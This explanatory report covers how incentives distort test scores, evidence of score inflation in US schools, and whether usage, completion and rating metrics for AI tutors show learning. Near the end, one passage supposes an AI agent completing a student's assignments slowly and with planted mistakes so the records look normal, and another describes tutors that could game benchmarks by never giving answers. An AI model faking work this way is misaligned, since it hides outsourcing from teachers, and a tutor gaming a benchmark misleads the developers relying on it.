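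The obvious answer is to reward writing as well. The trouble is that writing is hard to measure, so her pay would depend partly on luck, and most people want extra pay for taking on that kind of risk. In the model, this cost for one task is:

cost of risk = ½ × r × b² × v

Here r is how much the teacher dislikes risk, b is the size of the bonus per point, and v is the variance of the error in the measure. If v is very large, the bonus for writing should be close to zero. The bonus for algebra then has to be small too, or she will neglect writing. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. In the extreme case the best contract is a flat salary, even if the algebra test is excellent, so a school can't justify a strong reward just by showing that its test is accurate.

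In the model, schools can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that strong rewards for teaching basic skills don't draw anyone away from teaching higher-level thinking. Or they can use rules instead of rewards, such as a fixed number of writing lessons per week.

The harm a bonus does depends on what teachers would have done without it. Neal points out that students lose more to test practice in a school where teachers already do excellent work out of professional pride than in one where little good teaching happens. He also thinks the poor record of past incentive schemes is limited evidence about well-designed ones, because economists have rarely helped to design them.

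### A test that reuses the same 20 skills

A small example shows how far a score can move away from what students know. A course has 100 skills, and the final test covers the same 20 every year. A class knows 50 of the 100, including 10 of the 20 on the test, so its score of 50% matches the share of the course it has mastered. The class has time to learn 10 more skills.

If the teacher spreads the new learning evenly over the 50 unknown skills, the class will learn, on average, 2 of the 10 missing test skills and 8 of the 40 others. If she teaches to the test, the class will learn all 10 missing test skills and none of the others.

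| | Spread evenly | Aimed at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tested skills known | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Other skills known | 48 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Score on the usual test | 60% | 100% |
| True mastery of the course | 60% | 60% |
| Expected score on 20 skills drawn at random | 60% | 60% |

The class learns 10 skills either way, but in the second case its score rises by 50 points instead of 10. Nobody cheated, and each question still measures the skill it was written for. But the 20 tested skills no longer represent the other 80, because someone used the list of 20 to decide what to teach.

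The class could also have scored 100% after learning much less. If it had memorized the answers to the 10 questions without understanding them, its mastery would have stayed at 50%. Or the reward could have made the class work harder, as supporters of rewards say it does. If the class learned 14 new skills because of the test, the 10 tested ones and four others, its mastery would be 64%, better than the 60% it would have reached with no pressure. A school therefore can't tell whether the reward helped or harmed learning just from a high score, or from knowing that the score is misleading. It needs other evidence.

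The fresh random sample gives an estimate of how many skills the class knows, though with some noise. With only 20 questions, a class that knows 60 of the 100 skills will usually score between 50% and 70%, depending on which skills come up. Giving each student a different random set of 20 would make the class average much steadier, because some students' lucky draws would offset others' unlucky ones.

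### When the law matters less

The simplest way to protect a measure is to keep the stakes low. Campbell noted that people in Chicago distrusted the voting statistics despite elaborate safeguards, but widely trusted the census, which had almost none. He argued that this was because votes decided jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had until recently used the census for political decisions. An ungraded quiz that a teacher uses to plan Thursday's lesson is like the census in this respect. Students gain little by faking it, though some won't try very hard, so its scores can be too low instead of too high.

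High stakes are less dangerous when nobody knows exactly what the measure will cover. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses defenses of this kind, including secrecy, random choice, using several measures and settling the details of a measure only after the work is done. In the 100-skill course, drawing 20 new skills each year removes the advantage of preparing for last year's list. Replacing only half the list removes only part of that advantage. If the test keeps 10 of the old 20 skills and draws the other 10 at random from the remaining 80, a class that has learned all the old ones can expect 10 right answers from the first group and 5 from the second. Its score would be 75%, still 15 points above its true mastery of 60%.

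People often suggest using several measures, since it is harder to fake a quiz, an essay and a class discussion than just one of them. Campbell hoped this would work, but he noted that V. F. Ridgway, who had written about the side effects of performance measures in 1956, doubted it. Campbell also wanted to learn from how people uncovered corruption. An outside evaluator uncovered it in Texarkana and the teachers' union did so in a later experiment in Seattle, and neither earned money from higher scores.

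The best protection is a measure that is hard to raise except by learning. Neal calls this alignment, meaning that whatever raises the measure raises real performance in proportion. Someone who wants to do better on a supervised typing test has to type faster, so practicing for the test is the same as learning to type. Reading an unfamiliar page aloud in French and then discussing it is close to this, while a multiple-choice test on a fixed list of French words is further from it.

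How well a measure tracks learning can change even when the measure and the reward stay the same. Take-home essays were never a perfect measure, but a student who wanted a good grade without doing the work used to have to find someone to write the essay, usually in exchange for money or a favor. Now the student can get it from a chatbot in a minute.

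## What has test preparation done to the meaning of test scores?

In the United States, preparing students for particular tests has often made scores rise faster than students' knowledge of the subject. Researchers call the difference score inflation. They usually look for it with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that carries no reward. Most of the evidence predates AI tutors and comes from schools under pressure to raise their scores. It is relevant to AI tutors because they can also drill students on likely exam questions, for as long as students keep using them.

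### From teaching more to cheating

Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher at Harvard, has worked on score inflation since the 1980s. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) sorts the ways teachers respond to pressure for higher scores. The examples in this table are invented, except for the triangle question.

| What teachers do | Example | Does it raise knowledge? |
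|---|---|---|
| Teach more, work harder or teach better | An extra algebra lesson each week | Yes, up to a point |
| Reallocation | More time on tested topics, less on untested ones | Depends on what they drop |
| Coaching | Memorizing the side lengths that recur in triangle questions | Rarely |
| Cheating | Correcting students' answers after the test | No |

Reallocation can be an improvement, for instance if a teacher had been spending weeks on something minor. But it inflates scores when the topics she drops also matter, as with the class that learned only the 20 skills on its test. When teachers move time from science to math, students learn less science, but their math scores don't become misleading.

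Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, set out an early version of these categories. In their approach, each part of a subject has one weight in the test score and another in the knowledge that the score is supposed to represent. Suppose algebra and geometry matter equally, but algebra supplies 80% of the points on the test. A teacher moves time from geometry to algebra, and her students gain 20 points out of 100 in algebra and lose 10 in geometry:

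rise in test score = 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14

rise in knowledge = 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5

The students do know more than before, but nine of the 14 points are inflation.

After coaching, even a right answer to a single question may not show that a student understands the material. The Pythagorean theorem relates the sides of a right triangle, and test writers like triangles whose sides are whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5. One test-preparation book for the Massachusetts exams suggested memorizing the most common sets of these numbers. A student who does this can answer a question that uses one of the sets without knowing the theorem.

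Coaching works best when the same kinds of question come back every year. Koretz gives an example from New York's seventh-grade math test, which over four years had five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation. Four of them listed four numbers and asked for the largest. If the numbers are, for example, 3.2 × 10⁴, 8.9 × 10³, 5.1 × 10⁴ and 9.7 × 10², a student can learn to look for the largest exponent and, if two are tied, pick the one with the larger number in front. That correctly gives 5.1 × 10⁴, but the trick doesn't help her decide whether 5.1 × 10⁴ is more than 45,000.

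Test makers often repeat similar questions because adapting an old question is cheaper than writing a new one, and because the similarity makes it easier to compare scores from year to year. Koretz adds that surprises on an important test can bring angry protests from teachers and parents. This similarity makes scores more precise, but also easier to inflate. Some coaching is harmless or even useful, because students may score lower than they should when a question format is unfamiliar.

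### One district and two tests

Koretz describes a study that he and his colleagues ran in 1990 as the first to measure score inflation. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) does not name the district they studied, because districts saw taking part as politically risky. Another district had pulled out weeks before the testing. The district they studied was large, poor and urban, and its teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores, although they didn't face the formal penalties that became common later.

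Until 1986 the district gave its third graders a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C, and then it switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers picked classrooms at random and randomly divided the schools into groups that took different extra tests. In 36 schools, 840 students took Test C, for which nobody had been preparing them.

The scores are in grade equivalents, which count school years and months. A third grader at the national average in spring scores 3.7. These are the math scores of the median school:

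| Year | Test | Math score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the district's test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

The official results showed a dip in 1987 and then a full recovery. But on the old test, Test C, the median school was about four months behind where it had been in 1986. The gap between the tests in 1990 was a little wider than the table suggests, because Test C compared students with an older, lower-scoring national sample. With a newer sample, the Test C score was 3.7, about six months below Test B.

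Lack of effort on a test that didn't count can hardly explain a gap of six months. A few weeks after the official test, the researchers gave another group a different version of Test B, with new questions. This version didn't count either, but the scores were within one month of the official results, though practice on the official test could have hidden some lack of effort. The result also suggests that teachers weren't just teaching the exact questions on the official test. Their preparation seems to have matched the style and choice of topics that both versions shared.

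The tests may also have covered different math, so the researchers wrote their own test, which matched the content of Test B but used different kinds of questions, such as open-ended ones. They adjusted for its difficulty using students in two other districts. Students scored seven months lower on this test than on Test B in math, and three months lower in reading.

The reading results were less consistent. In 1990 the median school did about as well in reading on Test C as on Test B. Its Test B reading score had risen by only one month since 1987, so there may have been little gain to inflate.

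Phelps, a critic of this research, calls the evidence thin in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, partly because nobody outside the study knows which district or tests were involved. His title refers to a puzzle from the 1980s, when almost every state reported scores above the national average, like the children in the fictional town of Lake Wobegon. Phelps thinks researchers have paid too little attention to cheating by educators. His complaint about secrecy is fair, since nobody can repeat the study, but later research used named tests and public results.

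### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward and penalize schools according to their results on a new state test. Students mostly wrote out their answers or carried out tasks, so any score inflation would show that the problem wasn't limited to multiple choice. The legislature required the test to reflect the content of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students across the country. NAEP carries no rewards for schools, which made it a good audit test.

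Koretz and Sheila Barron's 1998 RAND study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, examined how much of Kentucky's gains on its state test was real learning. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about 0.75 SD on the state test, enough to move a student from the middle of the state to about the 77th percentile, but had not risen at all on NAEP. After three years, the gains in math were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), Koretz, Barron and colleagues report that teachers credited the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

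Texas had the most famous gains, known as the "Texas miracle." Students had to pass the state test to graduate, and scores affected how schools judged teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state's results with NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 SD on the state test, depending on the racial group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 SD for white students and 0.15 SD for students of color, about as much as in the rest of the country.

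The two tests also led to opposite conclusions about inequality. On the state test, the gap between white and Black students shrank substantially, and the state's education commissioner took credit for closing it. On NAEP, the gap widened slightly, and by 1998 it was about twice as large as on the state test. One possible reason is that teachers in low-scoring schools reported doing more test preparation. Another is that the state test was too easy for some students, which lets a lower-scoring group catch up on the test without catching up in the subject.

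Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests in math and science to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 between school averages. But school averages on the state math test had almost no correlation with averages on the other three (−0.07 to 0.03). Among individual students, the correlation was nearly 0.5. One explanation is that stronger students did better on every test, while some schools prepared for the state test much more than others. Because they had only 20 schools from one part of Texas, Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions about the whole state.

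From 1996, Chicago held back third, sixth and eighth graders who scored too low on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial test, and put schools with poor reading scores on probation. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, predicted what students would have scored without the policy, using earlier trends and students' past scores and backgrounds. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.30 SD above the prediction in math and 0.20 SD above in reading. There was no comparable jump on a separate state exam with lower stakes.

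Chicago used the same version of the test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Jacob could also see which questions students had improved on. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic math questions, such as arithmetic, and by 1.7 points on questions that needed estimation, data interpretation or problem-solving. Reallocation would produce this pattern, since the Iowa test emphasized basic skills more than the state exam did.

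In reading, students improved about equally on every type of question, but they gained more on later questions, with a rise of 3.6 points on the first fifth of the test and 6.7 points on the last fifth. Jacob attributes the larger gains at the end to students trying until they finished once the result mattered to them. This is a different problem from coaching. If students had given up early before 1996, their old scores were too low and the new ones may describe what they know more accurately, but the rise in scores overstates what they learned.

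### How an audit test can mislead

A gap between gains on two tests is evidence of inflation only if the gains should have shown up on both. Texas wrote its test to match its own curriculum, so a school that taught that curriculum well might reasonably gain more on the state test than on NAEP. Klein and colleagues didn't compare the content of the two tests in detail. Kentucky is a useful case because its test was meant to match NAEP. The 1991 study addressed the same problem by using the researchers' own test.

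Effort can differ too, because students have little reason to try on NAEP. Klein and colleagues argue that this should lower NAEP scores by about the same amount every year, so it shouldn't distort the gains. That holds as long as effort on the other test is also steady, which it probably wasn't in Chicago.

An audit test such as NAEP can also give a wrong result for a state because of who takes it. When Kentucky's fourth graders gained in reading on NAEP between 1994 and 1998, critics could point to students with disabilities whom schools had left out of the 1998 test. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) describes how a researcher used the state's own high-stakes reading test to check the NAEP result. He compared the excluded students with similar students who had taken the state test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

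A school's average on the high-stakes test can also go up without anyone learning anything if the school leaves out its weakest students. In Chicago, the share of students in special education rose from 11.6% to 13.9%, and many of these students either didn't take the test or didn't count toward the school's results.

### Students just below the pass mark

Schools often report the share of students who pass instead of the average score, which creates another way to raise the number. Suppose a class has 20 students and the pass mark is 60. Ten students are passing and four are at 58. Their teacher spends the month before the test on those four, and each gains four points. The other 16 get less of her time and lose two points each, though nobody who was passing drops below 60. The pass rate rises from 50% to 70%, while the class average falls by 0.8 points. If she is judged by the pass rate,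 she gets no credit for raising a student from 30 to 50, or from 80 to 95.

Jennifer Booher-Jennings, writing about Texas in 2005, called this "educational triage," after the way doctors in an emergency decide whom to treat first. Jacob's data from Chicago show a milder form. Students who had earlier scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates who had scored below or above that range. The cutoffs mattered most for these students, since a student needed to reach about the 20th percentile to move up a grade, and a school's probation depended on how many students reached the 50th.

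However, the difference between schools was much larger than the difference between students in the same school. Students in the weakest schools gained more than similar students in stronger schools, which suggests that most of the response was school-wide. There was also some sign of a tradeoff between subjects for weaker students, who improved less than stronger students in science and social studies, which didn't count.

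A state can also change its pass rate by changing the pass mark. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering the mark from 60 to 55 raises the pass rate from 50% to about 63%, with no change in what students know. States often have ordinary reasons for such changes, such as a new curriculum, but the changes happen often enough to make it difficult to compare results over many years. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) checked 204 combinations of state, grade and subject, covering state reading and math tests in grades 4 and 8. Between 2022 and 2024, 48 of them had a new score scale or new cutoffs. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests, all but 34 did.

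### Looking for cheating in the answers

A teacher who changes students' answers on a test leaves evidence in the results. Suppose eight students in a class give the same six correct answers in a row to hard questions, though most of them missed easier questions earlier in the test. Their scores jump that year and drop back the next, when they have another teacher. An excellent teacher can also raise scores sharply, but her students should keep more of the gain, and they wouldn't all have the same run of answers. No single clue proves cheating, so it makes sense to look for several in the same class.

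Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt searched Chicago's answer patterns for cheating by teachers. Jacob reports that cheating increased substantially after the city raised the stakes, but that the increase could explain only an extremely small part of the rise in scores. At least in Chicago, then, some teachers did cheat, as Phelps worries, but most of the gains that failed to appear on the state exam must have had other causes.

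### Gains that held up

Some gains did appear on the audit tests. Between 1992 and 1996, Texas fourth graders gained 0.25 to 0.43 SD in math on NAEP, substantially more than students nationally, though less than they gained on the state test. The state's full testing program began only in 1994, so it can't account for all of that gain. Kentucky's fourth graders showed no gain in reading on NAEP in the first two years of that state's program, but they had improved by 1998. Dee and Jacob's study of the effects of No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that required regular testing, also found gains on NAEP, notably in math.

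Two teams at the research organization RAND disagreed less about Texas's test scores than it seemed, because they asked different questions. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recalls that one team praised the state's NAEP results, and that a report by Klein and colleagues followed two weeks before the 2000 presidential election. The first team had compared states after adjusting for students' backgrounds, and Texas did well. Klein and colleagues asked whether the huge gains on the state test had also happened on NAEP, and mostly they hadn't.

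Tests can also reveal failures that grades hide. Before 1996, Chicago schools commonly moved children up a grade whatever they had learned. When the city first applied its new standard to everyone in 1997, nearly half of the third graders it covered fell short, along with about a third of the sixth and eighth graders. Their parents may have had no idea, since the children had moved up every year. In the Chinese county, too, closed-book exams showed how far AI users had fallen behind, while homework scores did not. Klein and colleagues don't want to abolish large-scale testing, but they recommend regular audit tests and suggest that schools judge students and teachers by different measures.

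### How much of a gain to believe

State tests still show larger gains than NAEP. For 2015 to 2024, excluding the pandemic, reardon and colleagues estimate the difference at about 0.05 SD every two years. From 2022 to 2024, scores on the state tests they could compare rose by an average of 0.05 SD, while NAEP scores hardly changed. If the difference lasted ten years on the same test, it would add up to 0.25 SD. An earlier study estimated a difference of 0.08 SD for 2003 to 2005, so the difference may have shrunk.

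NAEP is limited by its small samples of about 1,750 students per state in each grade and subject. Since 2015, its two-year changes have had a reliability of 0.38, which means that more than half of the variation between states in those changes is noise. State tests include nearly every student, so they are much more precise, but their scores rise too fast.

For this reason reardon and colleagues don't pick one test over the other. They use the state result to predict the NAEP result, and give it only as much weight as it has earned in the past. With their estimates for 2015 to 2024, the calculation is roughly:

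expected NAEP change = −0.01 + 0.22 × (change on the state's test − 0.04)

The average change was −0.01 SD on NAEP and 0.04 SD on the state tests. If a state's own test rises by 0.14 SD, the expected change on NAEP is −0.01 + 0.22 × (0.14 − 0.04), or about 0.01 SD, so most of the reported gain isn't expected to appear on NAEP. Some of the difference is probably inflation, but some may be real learning of things that the state teaches and NAEP doesn't test.

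## Do usage, completion and in-app scores show learning?

Usage, completion and in-app scores show what happened in the software. Some help predict later test results, but none shows on its own that a student learned anything. Schools still rely on them because state tests come once a year, while dashboards change every day. Software companies rely on them to sell their products and decide what to change.

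### Minutes and log-ins

Log-ins show that a student opened the software, and minutes show how long the student spent there. Both go up even when the student does very little during a session. They also don't show which part of the software the student used, which matters when a company adds an AI tutor to a program that already had many practice problems.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy together with its chatbot, Khanmigo, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were behind in math and already had remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, where Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but did not give answers. The other grades kept their usual lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included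 other practice software without a chatbot.

Students practiced for about 30 minutes a week, close to what Khan Academy recommends. In the second year, for which the researchers could analyze the messages themselves, 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercises in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

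Oreopoulos and Low also sorted the messages by type. They altered the examples slightly to protect students' privacy.

| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Minimal effort | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |

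A message count treats these alike. Even the largest group is hard to interpret, because a student who types "6 x 8" may be doing the minimum or exactly what the tutor asked.

Longer conversations aren't necessarily better either. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two tutors from the same biochemistry course at the University of Sydney. One gave answers when students pressed it, and its conversations averaged 9.0 messages. The other replied only with guiding questions until students showed they understood, and its conversations averaged 14.5. The stricter tutor may have made students think harder, but a company could lengthen conversations by making its tutor slower to give answers.

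In Tennessee, students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more on tests per school year than the control group. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practiced almost twice as long. Overall, the gain was about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. A separate study of Khan Academy without the chatbot estimated 0.005 SD per hour on average, and 0.009 SD in the classrooms where students turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. Ordinary practice can therefore account for the whole gain. The trial can't rule out that Khanmigo helped a little, because students got it and the practice at the same time.

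The same data show how easily usage can be credited with gains that came from something else. Attributing the whole gain to chats makes each weekly chat appear to be worth 0.04 SD, which the researchers find hard to believe. Among the students with Khanmigo, those who chatted more scored slightly higher. But among students who had mastered the same number of skills, neither chatting more nor spending more minutes made a difference.

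Usage can also fall because students are learning. Students left the remedial program once their scores were high enough, and by the last term 40% of the students in the study had left. The researchers kept everyone in the study, including students who no longer used the software. Keeping only those still in the program would have excluded the students who had improved most.

### Students who never log in

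In two trials of an AI reading tutor, students used it so little that the researchers couldn't tell whether it worked. Stanford researchers followed about 350 elementary school students in two districts, who were supposed to log on for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. The 74, an education news site, reports that among students meant to work with the AI on their own, just over 60% in one district and 53% in the other ever logged on.

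Across all students in the first district, average use was about two minutes a week. Those who logged on averaged 13.2 minutes a week, but they used the tutor for only four or five weeks on average, in a trial that lasted much longer. The higher average leaves out the students who never logged on and, it seems, the weeks in which the others didn't. To interpret a vendor's average, a school needs to know which students and weeks it covers.

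One of the researchers, Robinson, told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026): "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out." Oreopoulos and Low add that when the researchers assigned human tutors to encourage the children, usage went up but achievement didn't. The extra minutes may have been too few to matter, but this is experimental evidence that a school can raise usage without raising learning.

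Researchers call the general pattern the "five-percent problem." Barshay (2026) explains in *Same researcher, opposite results* that a product can greatly help students who follow its instructions, but typically only about one in 20 does. Suppose 50 of 1,000 students use a tutor as directed and gain 0.30 SD, and the other 950 gain nothing. The school's average gain is 0.015 SD, too small for anyone to notice, but the company can still advertise a gain of 0.30 SD for students who followed the instructions.

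### How keen students flatter a product

The 0.30 SD in that example was a real effect of the tutor. Usually nobody knows whether the product caused a difference like this, because the students who use a product most are different to begin with. An official whose district used a reading tutor told LA School Report that children who used it for the recommended number of minutes made progress in phonics. The tutor may have caused that progress, or the children who were already doing well may have been more willing to keep using it.

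A larger example is Goblins, an AI math tutor that 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, could use in 2025–26. Barshay reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equated this to about three extra months of learning, but the study did not randomly assign students to solve two problems a week.

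Even if Goblins taught nothing, its regular users could have finished 0.11 SD ahead of the others, as they did in the study. This would happen if 70% of the regular users and 30% of the others were keen students, and keen students gained 0.275 SD more in a year than less keen ones with the same earlier scores, since (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.275 = 0.11. Comparing students with similar earlier scores doesn't solve this, because students with the same scores can still differ in how hard they will work this year.

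The bias could instead hide a real benefit, because the district encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students, who might have fallen behind without it. Only a randomized trial could separate these explanations, and Accelerate hopes to commission one.

Whether Goblins avoided the five-percent problem depends on how usage is measured. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, which is impressive for educational software. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week, which is a more commonly recommended amount.

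Random assignment allows a fairer estimate for regular users. In the second year in Tennessee, the average effect on everyone in the chosen grades was 0.084 SD, but only about 60% of those students were in the remedial program at any one time. If the program did nothing for students who had left it, its effect on the rest was 0.084 / 0.6 = 0.14 SD. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder says he wants to anchor on this number. It is a reasonable estimate for a child who would take part all year. It is too high if students who left kept some of the benefit, and it measures the effect of the whole program, so it doesn't show that the AI tutor worked.

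### Participation in a course

Jing Liu, who ran the Goblins study, also led a randomized trial at the University of Maryland, where the changes in usage and grades are harder to explain. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in fall 2025. They picked 15 of the instructors at random to add an AI tutor to their course websites. The tutor answered questions using materials the instructor had selected.

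Students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students in other sections of the same course. Their recorded participation, which counts discussion posts, assignment submissions and quizzes on the course website, was 0.90 SD lower. They also viewed fewer pages and were active on fewer days. Across all the courses, including those that could only be compared with similar courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, though that estimate is less certain (p < 0.10). The difference was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others.

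Some of the drop in activity could be harmless, since a student who asks the tutor when the essay is due doesn't need to open the course page. Fewer quizzes and discussion posts are more worrying. Participation and grades fell together here, so an instructor who noticed the drop would have been right to look into it.

The tutor is unlikely to have caused most of the fall in grades, though. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only 15% of students in the study used it. If the whole fall came from those students, their grades must have dropped by 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 SD, enough to put a typical student near the bottom of the class. Only half of the instructors offered the tutor, so as many as 30% of students with access could have used it, but even then their grades would have dropped by 1.2 SD. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI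 Research Study* page also reports that the findings held for students who had access but didn't use the tutor.

Instructors who had the tutor may have taught differently, for instance by setting fewer online quizzes, which would lower "participation" even if students worked as hard as before. The result could also be due to chance, because with only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could move the average. The university has held off on a wider rollout.

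Participation can also rise without better exam results. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, an instructor who posts as rojasc describes a semester in which one section of a course could use AI and another couldn't. The AI section scored better on in-class clicker questions, reported higher attendance and felt more confident and engaged, but did no better on proctored exams. *Interact More, Learn More?* describes a randomized trial in a university marketing course, where having an AI tutor made no significant difference to performance. Among students who had the tutor, how often they used it didn't matter either.

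### Problems completed and mastery levels

A completed problem shows only that someone submitted an answer. A mastery level means the software has counted a skill as learned based on the student's answers, using a simple rule such as three correct answers in a row.

A student can meet that rule by luck if she answers enough problems. Suppose she has half learned a skill and has a 50% chance of getting each problem right. Her chance of getting three given problems right is one in eight, but her chance of getting three in a row somewhere is 51% over 10 problems and 79% over 20. If the software lets her continue until she succeeds, she will almost certainly reach "mastery" without getting any better. Requiring a longer run makes this less likely but also keeps students who know the skill practicing for longer.

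In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a mastery rule with more than 6,000 middle schoolers using a math program called NUMI in the same Tennessee district. They randomly varied whether students had AI help and whether they worked under the mastery rule, then tested them a week later. The rule led more students to get three answers in a row right, but it didn't by itself raise scores on the later test.

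Ranking classes by problems completed would have misled the school in the other direction, by putting the AI classes lower. Without AI, a student who made a mistake saw a worked example, which FutureEd notes is easy to skim before moving on. The AI tutor took the student through the mistake step by step. Students with AI therefore attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right and needed fewer attempts to recover from a mistake. The best sign of learning a week later came from students who had both the AI and the mastery rule, though their gain was only marginally significant and mostly on material they had practiced.

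Long before chatbots, students found ways to get through tutoring software without learning. They guessed until the software accepted an answer, or clicked quickly through the hints because the last one gave the answer away. Researchers call this "gaming the system." In 2004 Ryan Baker and colleagues found that students who often gamed the system scored lower on a later test than students with similar earlier achievement who never did. Kobler and colleagues cite a more recent study in which 94% of students gamed the software, so it is more useful to know how often a student does it than whether she ever has.

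Kobler and colleagues tried to measure something similar in conversations with AI tutors. They count how many times the tutor offers a hint or guiding question and how the student responds:

resistance = (demands for the answer + ½ × hints ignored) / hints offered

A student who got 10 hints, demanded the answer after four and ignored two would score (4 + 1) / 10 = 0.5. This score is more informative than a count of messages. But the researchers chose the weights from their own teaching experience because they had no data on learning, so nobody knows how well a low score predicts good exam results.

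An AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, can open an assignment, work through the problems and submit them. Students who paste questions into a chatbot leave a trace because they finish faster, as in the ALEKS records. But a student could tell an agent to work slowly and make a few mistakes. The minutes, problems completed and mastery levels would then all look normal. Comparing them would not reveal that an agent did the work, since it produced them all.

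Grades may already reflect work that students outsourced to AI. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades, and the effect points to outsourced work* describes a UC Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university. In courses with a lot of writing and coding, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT came out, and the effect appeared mainly in homework. Completion records for online practice are at least as vulnerable to outsourcing as homework grades, because students often do the practice at home, unsupervised.

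### Student ratings

A rating records whether students liked the help or thought it worked. Companies can collect ratings cheaply, and researchers use them often. Kobler and colleagues looked at 10 recent computational linguistics papers that tested AI tutoring systems with real students, and nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own estimates of what they had learned.

People often misjudge what helps them. In a Stanford AI Lab experiment described on the lab's blog, people answered college chemistry questions with help from different language models. The models they rated as most helpful weren't always the ones that helped them get the most answers right. The researchers think people put too much trust in replies that sounded confident, even when the replies were wrong. The experiment measured how well people did with the AI's help, and it shows that ratings can be a poor guide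 even to that.

The second experiment measured learning. People practiced parking a car in a simulator, and some of them got a personalized AI training program that encouraged them to drive in reverse. This group found reversing uncomfortable and frustrating, and rated their program less helpful than the others rated the ordinary training. But in a test afterwards, the group with the AI program parked better and reversed more often.

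This fits the theory of memory described earlier, in which easy practice adds less to storage strength. When a tutor supplies the next step, the work feels easy, and students can mistake that ease for understanding. In the experiment by rojasc, too, students with AI felt more confident but did no better on exams.

Ratings are still useful for predicting whether students will come back. Students won't open a tutor they dislike, so it can't teach them much. According to Barshay, Jing Liu suspects that Goblins reached some students who are often hard to engage because they could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. A school might reasonably use ratings to drop products that students hate, and use something else to choose among the rest.

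### When developers aim at these scores

Student ratings can lead a school to pick the wrong tutor, and a developer who trains a tutor on them can build the same mistake into every conversation. Developers commonly adjust a language model to give more of the replies people prefer. If students prefer replies that make a problem easier, this training produces a tutor that makes problems easier.

Scoring tutors by whether the student solves the current problem has a similar effect. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated lessons with a small language model as the student and a stronger model as the teacher. The teacher read the student's reasoning a few words at a time and could step in once. On 1,500 problems in math, code debugging and brain teasers, four AI teachers stepped in 90% of the time, on average after reading less than a fifth of the student's reasoning.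 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone.

In the short run, help from the AI teachers turned the simulated student's wrong answer into a right one 25.5% of the time, and a right answer into a wrong one 5.4% of the time. But it didn't reliably help the student solve a new problem that needed the same skill. A developer who ranked the teachers by immediate success would reward stepping in early. The student was a language model, so the experiment is better evidence of when AI teachers step in than of what children would learn. When people played the teacher on some of the brain teasers, they stepped in later and less often.

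A developer might respond by penalizing tutors that give answers away, as some benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) already do. But a tutor can then score well by never giving an answer, even to a student who is completely stuck. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, introduces TutorMoments, a benchmark for measuring whether a tutor gives the right kind of help at the right time.

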